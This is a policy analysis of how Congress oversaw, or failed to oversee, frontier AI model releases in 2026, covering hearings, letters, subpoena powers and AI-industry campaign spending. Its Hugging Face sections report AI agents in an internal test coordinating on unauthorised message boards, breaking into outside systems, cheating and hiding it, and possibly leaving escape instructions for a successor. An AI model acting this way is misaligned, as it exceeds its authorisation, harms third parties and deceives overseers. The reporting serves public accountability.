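GAO can get more information from the executive branch than most members of Congress can. It has a legal right to agency records and can sue if an agency refuses, but the president can block a suit over foreign intelligence records, and officials can block some suits over internal deliberations. The export-control law expressly preserves GAO's access. GAO has no general right to inspect private companies, although it can examine certain records of federal contractors. It could read CAISI's copy of a test report but could not demand the original logs from a developer that had merely volunteered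 a model for testing.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to monitor agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of their work on its own initiative, as in yearly budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets rules that help citizens and interest groups notice problems and complain, and responds when they do. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because other people do most of the searching and the complaints show which problems voters care about.

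The Congressional Research Service gives the example of long waits for care at veterans' hospitals in 2014. Journalists and an inspector general exposed the problem, and Congress investigated and changed the law. Veterans knew how long they had waited, but an AI company's customers cannot see that a model failed a test before launch, and outside testers who know may have signed confidentiality agreements. An outside victim may notice an attack, as Hugging Face did in July, but there is no outside victim to notice dangerous behaviour that stays inside a developer's own systems. Fire alarms about release decisions therefore depend largely on whistleblowers and on incident reports from the companies.

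The law protects federal employees who give information to Congress, though they must use approved channels for classified material. Developers' employees have less consistent protection. Existing laws protect them when they report matters such as securities fraud, but an engineer who thinks a release is dangerous may have no violation of law to report.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and the House has a companion bill. It would bar retaliation against employees and contractors who tell Congress, federal authorities or their own managers about violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let a foreign power steal AI technology, or a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. An employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and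 later go to court to seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

Even with such a law, Congress would get no warning about releases that no insider thought worth the risk of reporting. A committee could find some of these by picking several releases each year, including uneventful ones, and asking for the complete test record.

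### How a request might unfold

Suppose the House Science Committee wants the federal testing framework and the government's test results for GPT-6 Astra in January 2027. It first writes to Commerce, OpenAI and the three departments that share responsibility under the June order. It asks for the final framework but not the drafts, which avoids the strongest claim of privilege. For Astra, it asks for the full test record and the names of those who signed off.

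Commerce might offer a briefing but refuse to hand over the documents. The chair could then issue a subpoena, probably in February. The department would struggle to argue that the framework is confidential advice, because officials have already shown it to large developers. The committee could also subpoena any copy that OpenAI kept. A promise to the government to keep the framework secret would not by itself excuse OpenAI from complying.

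The executive might then sue OpenAI to stop it from handing over the framework. It sued AT&T in 1976, after a House subcommittee subpoenaed the company for records of national-security wiretaps. The appeals court refused to give either side a complete victory and told them to keep negotiating. A likely compromise today would let a few members and staff read the framework in a secure room without taking copies.

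Different House committees would probably receive different test results. OpenAI could give one committee its own unclassified results for Astra and any that the government had shared with it. The NSA's classified benchmarking, including the threshold that made Astra a covered model, would go to the Intelligence Committee. Unless the chairs agreed to let the same staff read both sets, no one in the House could judge the whole decision. UK AISI's unpublished results would be even harder to get, because a House committee cannot compel a British government body to produce them.

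If everyone negotiated in good faith, the committee might have most of the material by spring. A court fight with OpenAI could last most of 2027, judging by the Ferrer case, and the House would lack the Senate's clear right to sue. A fight with Commerce could last much longer. If it took as long as McGahn's, it would end in spring 2029, after the president had left office. The subpoena would have expired that January with the Congress that issued it, so the next House would have to issue a new one.

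## How did Congress respond to the release decisions of 2026?

Members of Congress responded to the release decisions of 2026 mainly by writing letters. Democrats sent most of them but could not compel answers because they were in the minority. Committees also held a few hearings, though no committee appears to have issued a subpoena over the release of a model.

| Date | Who asked whom, and about what | Tool | What came back | Likely main obstacle |
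|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | House Oversight subcommittee; AI executives and academics; AI in general | Roundtable | Opinions | Will |
| 3 June | Sen. Warner; Treasury secretary; the voluntary June order | Hearing | A defence of the order | Party control, legal power |
| 18 June | House members; Commerce; legal basis of the Fable 5 controls | Letter | Unclear | Cannot tell |
| July | House committee; Commerce's export-control chief; the same controls | Hearing | He said no other department had reviewed them | None on this point |
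| 31 July | Rep. Ogles; OpenAI; Hugging Face breach | Letter | Unclear | Cannot tell |
| 3 August | Five Democratic senators; the administration; policy on restricting models | Letter | No known reply | Party control |
| 10 August | House Democrats; OpenAI and Anthropic; security incidents | Letters | Partial answers | Party control |
| 10 August | 19 House Democrats; Speaker Johnson; hearings with chief executives | Letter | He preferred a meeting with executives | Party control, will |
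| 9 September | Sen. Hawley; OpenAI; Hugging Face breach | Inquiry | A hearing without OpenAI; no known written answers | Probably will |
| 9 September | Sen. Blumenthal; OpenAI; Hugging Face breach | Letter | Unclear | Cannot tell |
| 14 September | Sen. Schumer; the administration; frontier AI testing | Demand for a classified briefing | Unclear | Cannot tell |
| October | Sen. Warren and a colleague; the administration; industry influence on the testing framework | Letter | No known reply | Party control |
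| October | 20 House Democrats; OpenAI; whistleblowers and its model pause | Letter | Unclear | Legal power |

### The April roundtable and the June hearing

The House Oversight subcommittee met in April, soon after Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. AP reported that many members were openly worried about the model. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". But members also discussed how to attract AI firms to their districts, fake pornography, the war with Iran and federal workers' use of chatbots.

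To judge Anthropic's decision, the subcommittee could have asked what the tests had found and how the company chose its partners. Neither question requires much expertise, and the Republican majority could have held a hearing on Mythos alone. But members seem to have wanted an introduction to AI rather than an account of one release. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put "common sense guardrails" in place, though he was talking about new laws rather than oversight.

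Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 3 June that the order President Trump had signed the day before was a "watered-down" version of a draft Warner had seen. Bessent replied that the only change was a shorter deadline, 30 days instead of 90, for setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate work on software flaws. Warner said the draft had been "stronger than strictly voluntary" and moved on, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The text of the draft would have shown who was right, but Warner could not compel the administration to produce it, and even a committee chair might have faced a claim of executive privilege.

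### Letters to the administration

The five senators who wrote on 3 August gave the administration 30 days to provide an unclassified statement of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. According to MeriTalk, they argued that a "black-box" process would make American models look unreliable and push customers towards Chinese ones.

It is unclear whether the administration answered, but it kept the testing framework secret. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Elizabeth Warren and another Democratic senator had written to officials about the industry's influence on the framework. The senators had reason to ask, because large developers had already seen it.

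Writing these letters and understanding the answers did not require an engineer. The members who sent them could not get further because their party was in the minority. A Republican chair could have sent the same questions and followed them with a subpoena, so the majority's lack of will explains why nobody else tried.

On 14 September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing, China's access to advanced chips and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. It is unclear whether officials gave the briefing. They could have used it to share the government's classified benchmarking results, but senators could not have repeated those results in public, and one session would have had to cover three large subjects.

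Some Republicans also wrote to the administration. Mike Rounds, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of a White House task force on "super intelligence". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes the letter as a call for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats. The senators asked for better policy in future, which is easier for a member of the president's party than demanding reasons for a past decision.

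Congress may soon find it harder to learn who made a decision. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been told to report informally to a White House office. If that office starts directing their work, the administration will have a stronger claim of privilege.

### What the Hugging Face inquiries produced

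The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal OpenAI test. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI blamed mainly a research model it did not intend to release. The inquiries that followed were therefore about how a developer controls its models before release, not why OpenAI had put a particular model on the market. A committee would need the same evidence to judge a release decision.

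House members were the first to write to OpenAI. Ogles, the Republican chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted to understand the limits of safeguards and how to make testing environments more secure (Ogles, 2026). On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democrat, led a group of colleagues in sending OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

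OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that the company had pointed to a conference presentation, a blog post and outside assessments instead of releasing the logs members had requested. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI did provide some of the logs.

Rep. Casar had asked Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether the company had told anyone. Anthropic did not address the question, according to a statement from Casar's office, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar asked OpenAI and Anthropic to respond again by 15 September. He and 18 other Democrats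 had also asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with AI chief executives, according to Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify*. Most House committee chairs could have subpoenaed the executives themselves, although a headline on Stanciuc's article claims that only Johnson could put them under oath.

Senator Josh Hawley had more power than Casar because he was a Republican subcommittee chair. On 9 September he sent OpenAI 16 questions and a request for documents, due on 1 October. He asked why the company had let the test continue after seeing signs of "rogue" activity. METR's investigation had not established when OpenAI found out about the activity. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent six days at the company. They looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised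 message boards since May. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), Hawley also objected that the investigators could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity.

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Altman the same day. Citing the New York Times, Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) accused OpenAI of dictating the terms of the outside review. The two senators had noticed the most important gaps in a technical report, so something other than a lack of expertise probably held them back.

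OpenAI said publicly that it had already investigated the breach and published a detailed report (Boston 25 News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Hawley then invited Altman to a hearing on 30 September. Altman declined, though he had been due to meet Warner two months earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*).

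Outside experts testified instead. Chris Painter, METR's president, said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and some 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat and spent days trying to hide it, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The testimony gave senators a good account of what the agents did, but nobody from OpenAI was there to answer Hawley's main question, which was who had let the test continue.

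Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Hawley announced a bill to make companies liable for agents they design recklessly. By 4 December, no answers from OpenAI to his 16 questions had become public. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, had predicted that the company would not comply and called the inquiry a "mild concession" to public opposition. The lack of public answers fits that prediction, but OpenAI may have answered Hawley privately.

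Hawley could have tried to subpoena OpenAI. Under Senate rules he probably needed the consent of Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, or a committee vote. Kim had warned at the hearing that voluntary measures were not enough, so he would probably have agreed.

Five days after Hawley's hearing, officials from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google testified under oath before New York's city council. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said they had agreed to come only after it threatened subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). The companies did not send their chief executives, and Menin struggled to get direct answers. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even after a subpoena. Still, Hawley might have gotten an OpenAI witness by making a similar threat.

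In the last letter to OpenAI, sent at the end of October, twenty House Democrats went beyond requesting information and asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep the company's "model pause" in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Democrats could not have imposed these demands by subpoena even if they had controlled the House. Congress can compel a company to explain its decisions, but it would need to pass a law to make the company pause.

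### The case for restraint

Speaker Johnson argued in September that Congress should not rush to regulate AI, telling CNN that if it held an emergency session to do so, "we will lose the race to China". Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, a reporter asked Trump why the industry's leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves. "Because they're outstanding people," he replied, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

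Johnson's warning about haste was reasonable. The House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign, and a badly chosen threshold could remain in law long after the technology had changed. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar point on 29 September when he blocked Warner's attempt to pass a bill on pre-release testing without a normal vote. The bill did not yet have a number, and Cruz said he was working on a bipartisan alternative.

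Members disagreed about China, and not always along party lines. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried that slowing down alone would put the United States at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its own economy. His argument is a good reply to the claim that China would accept any risk, but China could strictly control its own agents and still try to build better models.

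Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked whether companies preparing for huge stock-market listings could be trusted to put safety before their share price. Two Republicans broke with their leaders. Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, and Hawley called for mandatory testing before release.

Most of the arguments against passing new laws do not apply to oversight. OpenAI could hand over its logs, and the Commerce Department could show a committee its testing framework, without delaying any American model. An investigation takes up engineers' time, and a leak could help Chinese developers, but a committee can reduce both problems by requesting less material and reviewing it in private. Fear of losing to China may explain why Republican leaders opposed new laws, but it is a weaker reason to leave questions about decisions already made unanswered.

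### How Republican chairs treated Nvidia

Republican chairs were much more forceful over Nvidia's chips. On 12 November, three House chairs gave Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang until the following evening to agree to an interview or face a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Banking Committee chair Tim Scott told Huang he could join "the cleanup crew or the cover-up crew", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing* reported that senators from both parties also voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he fails to appear at a hearing on 17 December.

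Republican control thus did not stop committees from threatening a company close to the president, or even a member of his cabinet. The committees already had these powers when Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June. This is the best evidence that a lack of will limited oversight of release decisions.

Nvidia was easier for Congress to oversee than Fable 5. Republicans who already wanted tougher export controls had reason to investigate an alleged Chinese spy and smuggled chips, and members could ask about both without understanding an AI evaluation. By November, Republicans had also just lost an election. The Nvidia case shows that they could have demanded documents about Fable 5, but it doesn't show that they would have understood the technical ones.

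### What changes on 3 January 2027

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). When the new Congress convenes on 3 January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which hearings to hold. Most House chairs will be able to issue subpoenas without Republican support. In the Senate, Democrats should have the votes to issue subpoenas in committee and to authorise a lawsuit if a developer refuses to comply.

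New chairs could begin by resending the unanswered questions from 2026, this time with a subpoena ready. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, will also receive requests like Casar's for hearings with chief executives.

Passing laws will be harder. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds majority in each chamber required to override a veto. A law making Commerce notify Congress of each restriction would need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

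House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or attackers compromise them. It will use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to work out what happened. Caucuses are informal groups without subpoena power, so this one will depend on what those contacts choose to share.

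### Which investigations are about model releases?

Democrats have promised many technology investigations, but few deal directly with release decisions. The statements that Hendrix and Jackson collected in late November for *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) are mostly about Nvidia and surveillance.

| Subject | What Democrats have announced or signalled | Connection to release decisions |
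|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and chip exports | Jeffries and Schumer promised investigations of the company and the administration | Indirect, though Commerce also restricted Fable 5 |
| Developers' disclosure of safety incidents | Part of the oversight agenda for 2027 | Close, since incidents are evidence about a model's safety |
| White House ties to industry | Among the subjects members have raised | Possible, if it covers the testing framework |
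| Surveillance | 27 House Democrats questioned 12 Homeland Security contractors | None |
| AI in schools | Casar and colleagues asked federal agencies to investigate Google | None |
| Data centres | Among the subjects members have raised | None |
| Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and the testing framework | No dedicated investigation had come to light by 4 December | Direct |

A few weeks dominated by the Nvidia scandal are a poor guide to a two-year agenda, and committee chairs can add subjects once they have staff and documents. The planned work on safety incidents is the most likely to lead to questions about releases, because a committee that learns of a serious incident will probably ask why the developer released the model anyway. The Nvidia investigations could also lead to such questions, since Lutnick and his export-control chief had central roles in both the chip decisions and the Fable 5 controls.

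Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January. Unless his Democratic successor takes up the OpenAI inquiry, Hawley will have to pursue his 16 questions from the minority.

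## Does campaign money from the AI industry weaken oversight?

Two networks of political groups, both funded largely by people and companies with money in AI, spent about $117 million on the 2026 elections, by the highest published counts. Nobody has shown that this money stopped an inquiry into a release decision, but such an effect would be hard to detect because a committee chair who decides not to issue a subpoena, unlike a member who votes for a company's bill, usually leaves no public record.

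Money could weaken oversight in several ways. Donors can help elect members who don't want to question developers, or make sitting members afraid of a well-funded opponent. Donors can also get meetings that other people can't, and they may influence who gets a committee post. Companies also pay lobbyists, who supply busy offices with information.

### Who paid for the two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and copied its method from Fairshake, a group funded by the cryptocurrency industry. According to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an industry using this method collects a huge sum, uses it to punish candidates who want stricter rules, and supports friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future does this through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Its super PAC Think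 Big concentrates on Democrats, while American Mission concentrates on Republicans.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $50 million given to the political network of that name by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million given by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The network wants a single federal framework for AI that would preempt, or override, stricter state laws.

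Public First opposes preemption and supports stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to counter Leading the Future. Scripps News reports that its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to one of the network's super PACs, according to Transformer's *Public First* (2026).

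Anthropic stipulated that its donation to Public First Action could not be spent on elections. The condition has a limited effect, because the donation can pay for the nonprofit's other work and leave more of its remaining money for campaigns. By the end of September, Public First Action had supplied about four-fifths of the money raised by the network's two main campaigning super PACs, according to the donor lists in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, so voters cannot find out whose money that was.

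Both sides have commercial interests. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks only the federal government should regulate AI, while Anthropic supports state laws such as those in New York and California. One federal rule would be cheaper for OpenAI to follow than many state ones. Anthropic could gain from rules that require what it already does and cost smaller rivals more. An investigation by The Lever, published in Truthout, reports that Anthropic supported a California safety law only after helping to weaken it. These interests don't make either company's arguments wrong. But members who owe their seats to Public First are as much a concern when a committee investigates Anthropic as members who owe theirs to Leading the Future are when it investigates OpenAI.

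Many of the advertisements contained little about this dispute. One quoted President Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and another praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. The candidates who benefited therefore cannot claim that voters chose them for their views on AI.

### How much the networks spent

After the election, NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own figures, had spent more than $63 million. Federal Election Commission (FEC) records of spending for or against particular candidates show much lower totals.

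| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total after the election (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spending on federal candidates in FEC records | $37.3 million, to 22 November (Citation Needed) | $26.4 million, to 1 December (Transformer) |
| Primaries (Sledge) | $27.4 million | $23.3 million |
| General elections, to 26 October (Sledge) | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
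| Candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |

About $17 million of Leading the Future's total is not in the FEC count. Some of it went to state races, including more than $2 million for advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. Political groups also have running costs. Think Big had spent $23.1 million in all by mid-October, but even by December it had reported spending only $18.8 million on candidates, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

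Public First's gap is larger, at about $37 million. It gave $3 million to a separate committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator who won a House seat, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Such donations may explain why the network counts 17 candidates when its super PACs reported supporting only 13. Its nonprofit also runs issue advertisements, which can praise a politician without asking anyone to vote. Outsiders cannot check most of the remainder, so the $63 million is best treated as the group's own claim.

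Fundraising announcements are an even less reliable guide. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Its super PACs' filings account for $80.8 million. The larger figure may include pledges and gifts to its nonprofit. Brockman later backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million.

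Meta built up its own funds, mostly for state politics. By June it had four committees, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an independent tracker. Two were dormant, with $45 million and $20 million. The other two worked on state races in Texas and Illinois, and Meta had spent $1.9 million in all. The largest, American Technology Excellence Project, aims partly to counter state regulation of AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Meta's money therefore matters more for state legislatures than for Congress's oversight of releases.

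### Why win rates prove little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, counting two of Leading the Future's uncalled races as losses. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would almost certainly have won without its help, so the gap is weak evidence that it was more effective.

Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. HR NEWS (2026), which summarises more of his figures, reports that 31% of Leading the Future's general-election spending went to competitive races. Most candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to WIRED reporting cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

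Other groups' results show how much a win rate depends on the political climate. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates that only 3% of the $345 million spent by the main super PAC for Senate Republicans backed winners. For its Democratic counterpart, the figure was 100% of $281.5 million. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so the difference is very weak evidence of the quality of either group's advertising. Across all groups, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races. This does not show that money wins elections, because donors prefer candidates who already look likely to win.

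Counting winners also gives small expenditures the same weight as large ones. Most of the candidates Public First backed won, but about 57% of its spending in FEC records went to one candidate, Alex Bores, who lost.

Money probably has more influence in primaries, especially in safe seats, where the primary often decides who goes to Congress. Primary voters cannot choose by party, and many have never heard of the candidates. Leading the Future spent most of its money on such contests. In Montana, its network bought $877,000 of advertising for Aaron Flint, who beat Al Olszewski by 30 points in a Republican House primary. Olszewski said he could not compete with that kind of money. But Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that Flint also had the president's endorsement, and advertising alone probably does not explain a 30-point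 margin. Flint lost the general election.

Donors may not get the policy they want even if they help to elect a candidate. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future's backers had paid for his advertisements. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's largest beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". The two networks have opposite agendas but both supported Kevin Hern for the Senate in Oklahoma, so his victory would count as a success for each.

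### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, wrote the state's AI safety law and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent $8.2 million against him in the Democratic primary, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Counts made before the general election put that support at $13.2 million, and the difference may come from late or amended filings. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39.1%, with 85% of the vote counted.

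The attack advertisements could have decided the race, since the margin was only four points. But Lasher also had endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, spent $10 million on his behalf. Together with the attacks on Bores, that brought spending on Lasher's side to $18.2 million, compared with $15 million on Bores's side. The two sides were therefore closer in spending than they appear when only the AI networks' money is counted.

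The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him close to winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). But Calvin wanted Bores's cause to look popular, and Bores also gained from $15 million of friendly advertising and from ordinary campaigning, so nobody can tell from one set of results how much the backlash helped.

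For oversight, whether the campaign frightened members of Congress matters more than whether it affected the election result, and it could have frightened them even if it had no effect on the result. A member considering a subpoena to OpenAI may remember only that a critic of the industry faced an $8 million attack and lost. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers so that they would not take political risks.

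The rest of the year gave members of Congress reasons to be less afraid. All of Leading the Future's reported attack spending was against Bores, who was not a member. The group targeted him because of legislation, so his case reveals little about what would happen to a member who only asked difficult questions. After the primary, OpenAI's employees objected to Brockman's donations, and Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group, spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a sitting California Democrat whom Leading the Future had endorsed, and he lost.

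Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects legislators to fear voters more than the industry's money. Some Democrats sounded unafraid of the industry. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). However, election-night promises are easy to make, and voters angry about data centres may not reward a legislator for spending months on a model's test results.

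### The South Carolina Senate race

Darline Graham, the candidate Leading the Future spent the most to elect, lost. She was a Republican senator defending a seat in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission, a super PAC in the network, and Building the Future, a newer super PAC that supports data centres, both advertised for her. NDTV Profit put their combined spending at more than $4.1 million, Miller and colleagues at $4.8 million, and Citation Needed, using later filings, at $5.2 million. Graham got 46.5% of the vote against Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had promised more protection for children online.

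Carson, of Public First, concluded that support for data centres "can't help you", but the result doesn't support so strong a claim. The money arrived in the final weeks, as the candidate's seat began to look vulnerable, and Republicans were losing in many other places. Spending on a candidate already in trouble will look ineffective even if it wins her some votes.

A victory for Graham would also have done little to protect developers from scrutiny, because Democrats would have controlled the Senate's committees even without South Carolina. A donor who wants to prevent subpoenas gains more from a friendly committee chair than from one more vote in the minority.

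### What studies of political money measure

The largest group of studies on campaign contributions looks at votes, and the main studies do not measure how hard Congress questions a company. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and voting in Congress. In roughly three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the unexpected direction. Members vote mostly according to their party, beliefs and districts, and donors tend to give to people who already agree with them.

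Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch looked for a financial return instead in *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020). If contributions buy valuable favours, a company should be worth more when a candidate it supported narrowly wins than when one narrowly loses. Chance plays a large part in very close elections, so companies that backed narrow winners should otherwise be similar to those that backed narrow losers. The researchers detected no benefit to the companies whose candidates won. In principle, this method could also detect favours that never come to a vote, such as a committee leaving a company alone, if investors knew about them.

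Neither result applies easily to 2026. The 2003 review came seven years before *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that led to super PACs. Fowler and his co-authors studied donations from companies' ordinary political committees, which may give a candidate only $5,000 per election. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, which might worry a member who would ignore a $5,000 cheque.

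The evidence that donors get better access is stronger. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet groups of its donors. It told randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors and told the others only that they were constituents. The member or chief of staff met 12.5% of the groups described as donors and 2.4% of those described as constituents. When meetings with other senior staff are included, groups described as donors were between three and four times as likely to get a meeting.

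Random assignment rules out the explanation that donors had more interesting things to discuss. The number of meetings was small, though, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Kalla and Broockman also measured only who attended, not whether anyone changed a vote or dropped a question. A committee that oversees model releases has to meet developers anyway. The danger is that senior people from the developers give it their account of a disputed test in person, while an outside tester or a software maintainer harmed by the model meets only a junior aide or no one.

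Donors also behave as if committee posts matter to them. When a party loses seats in the House, it also loses seats on committees, and some of its members have to leave those committees. Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer tracked donations to these members in *Money in Exile* (2016). Industries under a committee's jurisdiction gave less to the members who were removed and more to the other party's new arrivals. Losing a committee seat presumably doesn't change a member's beliefs, so the businesses were probably paying for access to whoever held power.

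*Money in Exile* measures what donors want, which may differ from what they get, but it suggests what to look for in 2027, when Republicans will lose committee seats and Democrats will gain them. If AI donors want access, their money should move to Democrats on the committees that deal with AI and export controls. Conway has already started trying to repair relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats. If donors mainly want to elect people who share their views, their money should keep going to the same candidates, whichever committees they sit on.

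The study closest to oversight concerns nuclear power. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that a company's political spending shows regulators that it has the means to fight them. In their mathematical model, an agency inspects big spenders less because a dispute with them would be more burdensome, and those companies then comply less with the rules. They tested the model against data on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of 63 privately operated plants and the owners' political spending, and found strong evidence that the agency monitored large spenders less.

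This mechanism doesn't require a donor to change any votes. It could apply to CAISI or the Commerce Department, and perhaps to a committee chair deciding which company to investigate first. But Gordon and Hafer studied a regulator with a fixed inspection programme, and companies that spend a lot may differ from others in ways the data do not capture. Large gifts also didn't stop executive branch officials from pressing OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in 2026. OpenAI's Brockman had given $25 million to the president's super PAC in the second half of 2025, according to *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile* (Singh, 2026).

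### What lobbyists supply

Lobbying is cheaper than a campaign. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Leading the Future later spent about five times OpenAI's total against Bores.

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) explains why such modest sums can matter. In their theory, lobbyists spend most of their effort on members who already agree with them. A member has many goals and too little staff time, so a lobbyist provides research, draft text and political intelligence for one of those goals. The member then does more work on that goal without changing his mind. A study of votes would miss this effect, because the member would have voted the same way anyway.

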